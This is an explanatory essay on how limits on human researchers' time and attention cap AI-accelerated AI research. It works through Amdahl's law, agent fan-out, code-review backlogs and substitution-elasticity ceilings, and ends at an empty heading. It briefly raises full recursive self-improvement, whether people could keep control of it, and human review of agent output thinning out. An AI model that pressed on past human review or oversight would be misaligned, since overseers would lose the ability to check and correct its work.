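# AI research limited by human bandwidth, and whether it can still bring disruptive growth

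## What it means for AI research to be limited by people

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. People did all of this work for most of the field's history. As of late 2026, AI models write code, run experiments and look for faults, while people choose what to work on, judge the results and decide what goes ahead.

Better AI can therefore speed up the research that produces better AI. But as long as each round of improvement depends on human work, people limit the pace, because their working hours can't be multiplied the way a program can be copied. This raises the question of how much people slow the research. It also raises the question of how much the wider world could still change, including whether research under this limit could deliver in a few years what would once have taken decades, and whether societies would cope.

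In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (full passage in Salvaggio (2026), *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good's argument leaves no role for human researchers because it starts from a machine that surpasses them at everything. The AI systems of 2026 do some of the work of improving AI, but they surpass researchers only in some areas, and people still do the rest.

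### One round of development

A company that builds large AI models follows much the same steps each time. Someone has an idea, such as a new way to select the text a model learns from, and someone writes the code to try it. Researchers usually test the idea on a small model first, because large ones cost too much to train for every idea. They then read the results and judge whether the gain is real and will hold at full size. Ideas that pass go into a large training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers. This produces a new model, which researchers use for code and experiments in the next round.

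*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work of AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

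AI took on engineering work first. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code going into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The essay also describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, compared with the two to three days the job would normally have taken.

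The scientist's job has also changed, though less. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company scored answers by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A ready-made score greatly helps an automated researcher, but many research questions don't have one.

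The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes much the same division. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This takes what researchers usually call research taste, the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

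### Between a tool and a machine that builds its successor

A human-bounded loop is a cycle in which better AI speeds up AI research, but people must still do part of the work before each new improvement. The speed of the loop depends partly on researcher bandwidth, which is how much directing, reading, checking and deciding researchers can do in a given time.

Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI models as just another tool for researchers, like modern programming languages after machine code or spreadsheets after paper. The comparison is fair up to a point, but AI research produces better AI, whereas an accountant using a spreadsheet doesn't produce a better spreadsheet. Even this is a difference of degree, since most technologies contribute in some way to their own improvement, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.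 If anything sets AI apart, it is how much a gain in one generation of models adds to the next.

Their basic model is a feedback loop with three links. First, research raises algorithmic efficiency, which means developers need less computing power (compute) to train a model to a given level of capability. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. Second, higher efficiency, together with the compute available, produces more capable AI. Third, more capable AI does more of the research. Human labour enters the model at this third link. If AI can help with only some parts of research, a shortage of people for the other parts means that a gain in capability leads to less new research than it otherwise would.

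Full recursive self-improvement is at the far end, and AISI equates it with complete automation, in which no part of the cycle needs human intervention. Some use the term more loosely. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, in November 2026 called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. But the article describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models, which is a human-bounded loop because the scientists are still involved. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at the company distinguish the two in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might pass from human level to superintelligence. They regard "weak" loops that need people as already under way, and reserve the most dramatic possibilities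 for systems that improve themselves without help.

Human-bounded research could still be fast. Toner and colleagues describe two ways people could stay necessary, each leading to a different speed. AI might automate coding and experiments but never the planning of whole research programmes, which would keep progress at a manageable pace. Or each wave of automation might expose new kinds of work that only people can do, so that people remain central while the research as a whole moves very fast. The workshop's participants disagreed about which to expect.

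### Three futures

Favaro and Clark lay out three ways things could go.

The trend could stall. More chips and data may never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or chips and electricity may run short. Favaro and Clark think this unlikely, and expect large changes even if it happens, because the economy has hardly begun to use the models that already exist. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security effort, one Claude model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and patching them in time became harder than finding them. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar view by considering the falling cost of computing. If the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold each year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years. So some disruption would come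 without any further feedback, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the feedback loop.

Or the gains could compound while people keep setting directions and judging results. This is the human-bounded loop, which Favaro and Clark believe is probably coming. They imagine companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. They also report that the limits have begun to show at Anthropic, where code is written faster than colleagues can review it and staff have more ideas than the company can pursue. The parts of a process that have not sped up come to set its pace, a principle engineers know as Amdahl's law.

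Lastly, AI systems could become able to design and build their own successors. People would then move to oversight and verification. The supply of compute and how quickly AI finds more efficient methods would determine the pace of development. Favaro and Clark are least sure about this future, including whether people could keep control of it.

Anthropic sells these systems, so its forecast warrants the same caution as any company's forecast about its own product. Still, the middle future requires the fewest new assumptions, because in it the division of labour of 2026 continues with better models.

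### How much faster is "faster"?

Claims about AI and the speed of research often mix up three quantities. A task speedup is how many times faster one piece of work gets done with AI than without it. For the crashing training jobs, the work took two hours instead of two or three working days, a task speedup of roughly ten. A researcher speedup is how many times faster researchers would have to work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. A progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities, or results in another field, improve than before.

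A calculation by Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how far apart the three can lie. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else: thinking, writing, talking to colleagues. AI makes the coding eight times faster and does nothing for the other half. Kwa uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to the power of its share. Code output goes up eightfold, other output stays where it was, and the researcher speedup is

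$$8^{0.5} \times 1^{0.5} \approx 2.83.$$

Progress needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. A rough rule that Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. With the same chips as before, the progress speedup is

$$2.83^{0.55} \times 1^{0.45} \approx 1.77.$$

The same AI system has made coding eight times faster, researchers nearly three times more productive, and progress less than twice as fast. The weights are guesses, and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Other weights would change the results, but any formula that leaves part of the work at its old speed will give an overall speedup of less than eight times.

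A claim that progress has sped up also needs to specify a baseline and a cause, since capabilities can improve faster simply because a company buys more chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that specifies both. To meet it, progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research, rather than growth in compute, must plausibly explain the difference.

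### Compression, acceleration, explosion

Compression is the number of years of progress at the old pace that fit into one calendar year. If the progress speedup holds steady, compression equals the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, a compression of about two. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict larger figures, with many years of progress within months once AI agents automate the research.

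Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition than high compression, which can stay constant. It requires progress to keep speeding up while outside inputs such as people and chips stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as an elasticity, which measures by how many percent one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If one percent more algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than one percent, once all the feedback has had its effect, efficiency grows ever faster. If it raises the rate by less, growth tails off unless someone adds people or chips.

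An intelligence explosion, as growth models define it, is even more extreme, because capabilities become infinite in finite time. If capabilities double in one year, then in half a year, then a third, then a quarter, growth speeds up forever, but the times add up without limit, so capabilities are finite on every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last (one year, a half, a quarter, an eighth), the times add up to two years, by which point the model has run through infinitely many doublings. No real system will do this, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to flatten any such curve well before then. In common use, "intelligence explosion" means only a very rapid runaway of AI improving AI. Automation alone does not guarantee even this milder version, although Good supposed it would. Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback can die away if ideas become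 harder to find or if some necessary input runs short.

### The argument in four premises

The case that a human-bounded loop could still transform societies needs neither an explosion nor self-sustaining acceleration. It rests on four premises:

1. AI makes AI researchers much faster, although people stay necessary.
2. Faster researchers raise the pace of AI progress, and the pace stays high for years.
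3. The progress reaches the world outside the laboratory.
4. Change that outruns people's ability to adapt is disruptive, even if growth stays bounded.

Favaro and Clark argue that Claude could make researchers much faster even if it never acquires good research taste. If setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude handles the rest, each person can direct far more work than before. But directing work includes checking it, and the amount to check grows with Claude's output, as Favaro and Clark's own trouble with code review illustrates.

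Achieving "decades in a few years" requires a large speedup that lasts. To fit twenty years of progress into four, research would have to average five times its normal rate. The doubling that METR estimates for Anthropic would produce eight years of progress if it lasted for four. But companies keep adding outside inputs such as chips, so progress could stay fast for as long as they can afford to, even without runaway feedback.

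Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how easily an AI that could do AI research would succeed outside the lab. Some found it self-evident that it could do most other things too. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field, and slow trial and error in fields where experts cannot find answers by reasoning alone. These delays would also give governments time to respond.

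The last premise compares the speed of adaptation with the speed of change. Suppose a legislature needs four years to write a law on some use of AI. At the old pace, the technology advances by four years in that time. If five years of progress are compressed into each year, it advances by twenty, and the finished law covers a technology that people stopped using long before.

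## What researcher bandwidth consists of

AI can make researchers much faster only if they have time for the work it leaves them. The most obvious limit is their working hours. Within those hours, a person can concentrate on only one hard problem at a time, and can read code, results and proofs only so fast. Someone has to turn rough aims into tasks with a clear end point for agents, and choose which directions should get chips and attention. Researchers who share code, chips and a goal also spend part of every week finding out what their colleagues are doing.

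Hiring helps with some of this. Twice the staff have the hours to specify and review about twice as much work when the pieces are separate, like a hundred unrelated bug fixes. But hiring doesn't let anyone think about two problems at once, and it doesn't shorten a chain of decisions in which each depends on the last result. If a project needs ten experiments in a row, and someone must think for a day about each result before designing the next, the thinking takes ten days whether the company employs one such person or fifty.

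Coordination gets harder as a team grows. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to agree, and a team of 20 has 190.

Adding people helps only partly with choosing research directions. More people can propose and assess ideas, but a company has limited chips, and its priorities have to fit together. Anthropic's staff already have more ideas than the company can pursue, so someone has to decide which to drop, and each new proposal adds to what they have to read before deciding. Models are getting better at these choices, but as of mid-2026 people at Anthropic still made them.

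### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person can take in information and act on it at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The estimate comes from counting how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar figure. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, which is roughly 12 bits a second. Other activities differ more, with about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits and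 28 to 45 for reading English, so 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The related finding about attention is more useful for research. The eyes and ears process a great deal in parallel, but Zheng and Meister conclude that the central part of thinking is strictly serial. People with two competing tasks have to delay one, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Better equipment would not change this. Zheng and Meister expect a brain implant to carry about 10 bits a second between a person and a computer, which a telephone can already do.

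*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate of 10 bits per second covers only information that changes the outcome of a particular task. It is therefore not a speed limit for research. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely experiments takes 10 bits, or one second at this rate, but reading the proposals at a minute each takes 17 hours. The 10 bits also don't measure the thinking needed to choose well or the consequences of the choice, since a single "yes" can start a training run on thousands of chips.

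The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but notes that counting unconscious processes, such as walking, could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). This may matter for research if an experienced scientist's sense that a result looks wrong is partly unconscious.

### How many agents one person can run

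If people can attend to only one thing at a time, they can still supervise several agents by taking turns. Robotics researchers worked out the arithmetic in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far, and on how much attention it then needs:

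$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time alone} + \text{attention}}{\text{attention}} = \frac{\text{time alone}}{\text{attention}} + 1.$$

Suppose an AI agent works alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a person's attention. While it works, the person can give five other agents 10 minutes each. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle, is therefore 50/10 + 1 = 6. Either doubling the time alone to 100 minutes or halving the attention to 5 minutes raises fan-out to 11.

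One of these quantities often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take more effort than it saves. Long instructions for a coding agent can present the same problem. The more robots a person runs, the more they have to remember, so each robot needs more attention. People who don't trust a robot also step in sooner than they have to.

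The formula also assumes that the person never falls behind. In the example, six agents take up every minute of the person's hour. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that threshold would limit the person to four agents.

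Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Waiting time is added to attention time, so if each agent in the example waits ten minutes per cycle, fan-out drops from 6 to 50/(10 + 10) + 1 = 3.5. In their simulation, where one operator supervised four unmanned aircraft, including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. The cut was still 36% for a highly automated system in which operators stepped in only for exceptions. The largest cause was operators failing to notice that an aircraft needed help.

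These percentages probably don't carry over to AI research. An aircraft that waits too long may miss its target, while a coding agent that waits mostly wastes time and some compute. But an agent that has misunderstood its task can keep producing plausible work for hours, which makes it harder to notice that it needs help.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) accounts for trust by separating the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can. It reports that the two most common older models overestimate fan-out. If an agent can work alone for 50 minutes but its supervisor checks on it after 20, the number of agents one person can supervise drops from 6 to 3. The agent's ability sets the upper limit, and people reach it only if they know how far to trust the agent.

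### Review limits the number of results

Fan-out counts running agents, but a researcher needs finished results that someone has checked. If each result takes 20 minutes to review, a 40-hour week has room for

$$\frac{40 \times 60}{20} = 120$$

results. This holds whether ten agents are running or ten thousand. If they produce 200 results a week, 80 more pile up each week, and after ten weeks the reviewer has a backlog of nearly seven weeks. Even 120 is generous, because it leaves no time for anything else. Someone who spends half the week in meetings and planning can review 60.

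This calculation does not include the time an agent works alone. Agents that can work alone for longer raise fan-out, but they don't raise the number of reviewed results unless each result takes less attention. Otherwise, the gain has to come from more valuable results. If an agent uses its extra time to produce something twice as valuable, and checking it still takes 20 minutes, the reviewer's week produces twice as much value.

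Software companies have run into this limit in code review, where a colleague reads each change before it enters the shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Reading every line as carefully as before would still have taken about eight times as long, and human review became a bottleneck.

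Anthropic responded by adding an automated Claude reviewer, which now looks for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes before they can merge. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a substantial gain, because very good engineers had missed those bugs, but Claude would still have missed about two thirds of them.

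*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies another company before and after it introduced a "2x" mandate. The share of pull requests (proposed batches of code changes) that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. After the mandate, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. These changes received more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests the delay came from reviewing rather than extra revisions.

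Code from people who run many agents seems to get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of the changes from people running fleets of agents. AI-written changes as a whole got somewhat less review than others, but weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap. The amount of code one person submits may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote it.

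Automated review has not clearly solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company, found that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and developers who were already behind may have been the keenest to use it. The strategies developers found most useful were more organisational support for review, more checking before code reaches the reviewer, and saving reviewers' attention for what matters most. All of these ration human attention. A company can handle more than 120 results a week by having people read less, but then it relies more on whatever does the rest of the checking.

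### Liang's novelty bottleneck

So far we have assumed that each result needs a fixed amount of attention. That amount could instead grow with the size of the task, and then giving agents bigger tasks would save less attention than it seems. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) offers a simple model of how this could happen.

Liang treats a task as a series of $E$ decisions. A fraction $\nu$ of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those. The person also has to check the output, correct mistakes and break the task into pieces that an agent can handle. If each of these costs a fixed amount per decision, total human effort is

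$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E,$$

where $c_v$, $c_c$ and $c_d$ are the average costs per decision of checking, correcting and breaking up the task. Double the task and the human effort doubles.

One of Liang's simulations adds up the effort a task takes, excluding the work of breaking it up. The task has 1,000 decisions, of which 10% are novel. Specifying each novel decision takes one unit of effort, for a total of 100 units. Checking takes 0.05 units per decision, or 50 in total. The agent gets 5% of the routine decisions and 70% of the novel ones wrong, and each of these 115 mistakes adds two units, or 230 in total. The whole task takes 380 units, and one twice as large would take 760.

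A better agent reduces the human effort needed but doesn't change this pattern. With 30% novel decisions, Liang's weaker agent needs about 840 units of human effort per 1,000 decisions. A stronger agent, which makes fewer mistakes and fixes most of them itself, needs about 360. But specification takes 300 of those 360 units, because the stronger agent is no better at guessing what the person wants.

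Longer tasks need more correction because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% likely to be free of mistakes, someone must check every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability, one check every 223 steps is enough. That is about a tenth as many checks, but a task with twice as many steps still needs about twice as many.

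Liang concludes that human effort either stays proportional to the size of the task or, if novelty and all the other sources of human work disappear, becomes a small fixed amount, with no intermediate case.

In the model, a larger team can divide the work further, but its members spend more time coordinating, and fast agents give each of them more output to fit together. In Liang's example, agents that multiply each person's output by ten reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18, but the shortest time to finish falls only from 100 units to 55. Liang chose these numbers for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A company could also reduce the effect by splitting a project into parts that need little coordination.

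Liang calls the model's main result "essentially bookkeeping": if every decision takes some effort, the total effort grows with the number of decisions. The simulations build in the same assumptions, so they can't confirm them. How far to trust the model depends on whether those assumptions fit real work.

The model's weakest assumption is that decisions are independent. One instruction often settles many of them, as when a researcher tells an agent to follow the format of last year's experiments. Liang accepts that such hierarchies could make effort grow more slowly than the task, a middle ground the model rules out. The model's division of decisions into novel and routine is a smaller problem, because an agent that guesses right 70% of the time still leaves some work per decision.

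The pattern could also break if agents learn during a task, which Liang assumes they don't. If the chance of a decision being novel fell in inverse proportion to the number already made, 1,000 decisions would include about 7 novel ones, and a million only about 14. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, and adds that the novel fraction shrinks anyway as work becomes familiar. The model therefore describes only one task with one generation of agents.

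Liang assumes that people know what they want at the start, but in exploratory research they often find out only when they see partial results, which keeps them involved for longer. When a goal can be stated in a sentence and a computer can score the answer, human effort can stay constant however long the agents work. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, which had a ready-made score, came close to this.

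Checking results also takes researcher bandwidth, but the amount of checking need not grow with the output. If a random sample of 300 results contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, whether the agents produced 3,000 results or 3 million. Sampling works when a few mistakes are tolerable, but when a single mistake could invalidate the whole result, as in a mathematical proof, a person or a program has to check every step.

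### What machine-checked proofs leave to people

Computers can now do that checking for mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. In 2026 AI systems used it to solve several famous open problems, and their proofs show how the human workload changes when one kind of checking takes almost no human effort.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, concerns whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random inputs. The start-up PSI announced on 6 November, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), that its research system had proved it using a non-public Anthropic model. The theorem limits the advantage on such inputs to at most a polynomial one, which is far smaller than an exponential one. According to the Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну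 гіпотезу* (InternetUA, 2026), the system had a complete proof by the third day.

People began to examine this proof quickly too. InternetUA reports that by 8 November a mathematician had made an additional check and a physicist had studied the Lean version. Some of that work probably took place before the announcement. Also on 8 November, Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, treated it as settled in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). According to InternetUA, independent expert review was still under way, and four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were studying the proof and preparing a shorter version for other mathematicians.

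A committee of five physicists and mathematicians took weeks to examine an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. OpenAI announced the proof in late October. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they hoped to finish checking the Lean proof "very soon". They had checked and reported on it by 25 November, about a month after the announcement. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, gives an indication of how fast its systems can search. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that 10,000 agents completed that search in less than four days.

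A computer had already verified that the formal proof was valid. Douglas and colleagues explain that the hard question, left to the committee, was whether the theorem it proved was the one announced. For example, someone who wanted to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) might accidentally write down only that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean would accept a correct proof of that much easier statement. Similarly, OpenAI's first formal theorem was a bit too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

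By then, the committee had more material waiting. It released the rest of what OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed, and said it could not promise to review every submission it had received from others.

Still, machine checking saves people an enormous amount of reading. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second, 40 hours a week, would need more than two years to finish it. Because Lean checks the proof, people can concentrate on the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter.

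Understanding a proof takes more than knowing that it is valid. The quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of an open problem in 2016 and always meant to return to it. Then a colleague sent an AI-assisted write-up of the full result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen admits to having been too busy to look at it, but presumes it is correct and mentions that there is supposedly a machine-checkable version in Lean. Machine checking makes that trust reasonable, but it doesn't teach Yuen the ideas in the proof, which might help with the next problem.

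These proofs are also evidence against Liang's conclusion that agents speed up the use of existing knowledge but not exploration at the frontier. In Liang's model, "novel" refers to what the agent can't predict about a person's wishes. But a proof can be entirely new to mathematics even when the person can say what they want in one sentence.

AI research gets less help from this kind of checking because few of its questions can be stated precisely enough for a computer to verify the answers. Lean could confirm that a piece of training code meets its specification, but finding out whether a new training method produces a better model takes experiments. People then have to judge whether the experiment measured the right thing. For instance, Anthropic's weak-supervision agents closed almost the whole gap in their experiment, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

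## How a fixed human share caps the speedup

Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup of a whole project when people still do some of the steps. Computer designer Gene Amdahl made the original argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be split among them, so with enough processors, the rest of the program accounts for most of the running time.

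### Amdahl's law for research

Suppose a project takes 100 days without AI. People must still do 10 days of the work, and AI does the other 90 days' worth 100 times faster. The AI's share then takes 0.9 days, so the project takes 10.9 days and the researcher speedup is 100/10.9, or about 9.2. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would take 10 days, so the speedup cannot exceed 10.

In general, let $h$ be the human share, which is the fraction of the original working time that goes to steps people must still do themselves. AI does the remaining $1-h$ of the work $s$ times faster. The human steps take as long as before, so the speedup is

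$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

As $s$ grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches $1/h$. A human share of 25% caps the speedup at 4 times, and a share of 1% caps it at 100 times.

Making agents faster soon stops helping much. With a human share of 10%, the speedup is 5.3 when AI does its part 10 times faster, 9.2 at 100 times and 9.9 at 1,000 times. A company whose agents already work 100 times faster would gain only 8% in overall speed by making them another ten times faster, but 83% by cutting the human steps from 10 days to 5 and giving the other 5 days of work to the agents.

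Liang applies this arithmetic to a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that each depend on the last, the maximum speedup is tenfold, and the century would take ten years only if the routine work took no time. With a tenfold speedup of the routine work, which Liang considers plausible, the century takes 19 years. Compressing it into five would require a human share below 5%.

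### Measuring the human share

The human share is a share of time, so counting pieces of work can badly misstate it. Suppose 100 code changes used to take an hour each. AI now writes them all, but a person still spends three minutes steering each of 90 of them. People are involved in 90% of the changes, but the human share is only 4.5 hours out of 100, which caps the speedup at about 22 times. Counting can also understate the human share. If people handle only ten changes, but those ten used to take five hours each and the other 90 took half an hour each, the human share is 53% and the speedup is capped at less than 2 times.

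The human share also has to be measured against the *original* working time. In the 100-day project, AI cuts the total to 10.9 days, and human steps fill 10 of them. Measured at that point, human steps take 92% of the project's time, although their share of the original time is still 10%. Dividing 1 by 0.92 shows how much faster agents alone could still speed up the project, which is by a factor of at most 1.09.

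Checking agents' output adds to the total time, so it lowers the speedup just as the original human steps do. If the 100-day project needs five days of checking, it takes 15.9 days, and the speedup drops from 9.2 to 6.3.

Measuring the human share therefore requires a list of research tasks and the time people spent on each before AI helped. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Favaro and Wright took a step toward this by sorting Anthropic's model research and development into 378 categories, weighting each by staff time and rating how far AI had automated it. They published only overall shares, so outsiders can't use the list to calculate a limit on the speedup.

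### Doing more of what AI makes cheap

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But if experiments take less time, researchers can run far more of them for each decision. Liang mentions Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's, which holds the time fixed and measures how much more work fits into it. For example, a researcher might spend one hour deciding what to do and nine hours running experiments. With agents that work 100 times faster, those nine hours produce 900 hours' worth of experiments, so the researcher gets 90 times as much work done in the same ten hours.

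Whether it is 90 times as much *research* depends on how well extra experiments make up for scarce thought. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. At zero, a project needs its inputs in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one input replaces the other. A standard production function with a constant elasticity is

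$$R = \left[h\,H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-h)\,A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $R$ is research output, $H$ is human work and $A$ is the work that AI can do. All three start at 1, and $h$ is now the weight on human work.

If human work stays at 1 and AI does $s$ times as much, the function becomes Amdahl's formula when $\sigma$ is 0.5, because the exponents equal −1. When $\sigma$ is infinite, it becomes a simple sum, which is Gustafson's formula. When $\sigma$ is 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa used to convert an eightfold coding speedup into a researcher speedup of 2.83, compared with the 1.8 that Amdahl's formula would have given.

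If $\sigma$ is below 1 and AI labour grows without limit, the AI term vanishes and output approaches

$$R_{\max} = \left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

With a human weight of 0.2, the ceiling on the speedup is 5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and $5^4 = 625$ at 0.8. At an elasticity of 1, there is no ceiling. A modest change in the elasticity, which is hard to measure, therefore turns a tight limit into almost none.

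The differences are smaller at levels of AI labour that a company might reach. With 100 times as much AI labour, the three elasticities give speedups of 4.8, 24 and 40. Even 10,000 times as much gives a speedup of only 163 at an elasticity of 0.8, far below the limit of 625.

This calculation keeps the amount of human work fixed. But when AI takes over four fifths of the tasks, the people who used to do them can join the remaining fifth. Tadepalli's model allows for this, and its ceiling on research capacity relative to unaided researchers is

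$$\left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

With $h$ at 0.2, this is five times the earlier ceiling, because each human task gets five times as much labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if human work stays fixed | Ceiling if freed researchers move to human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.61 | 12 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 625 | 3,125 |
| 1 | none | none |

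Amdahl's ceiling of 5 appears in both columns. In the version where researchers can move, it corresponds to an elasticity of zero, because people in the 100-day project also go straight to the human steps of the next project, while the mix of work stays the same.

Which column fits better depends on whether people can move to other work. An engineer whose coding work disappears may not be good at choosing research directions, in which case the company gains spare hours but little extra judgement.

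Nobody has a precise estimate of the elasticity of substitution between human judgement and AI labour in AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from an economic model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At a human weight of 0.2, with researchers free to move, that range gives ceilings from 5 to about 13,000. The argument for an elasticity below 1 is mostly intuitive. Tadepalli points out that standard growth models, which add all research labour together, imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that seems wrong, then quantity can't fully replace quality, at least for some tasks.

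### Weak links

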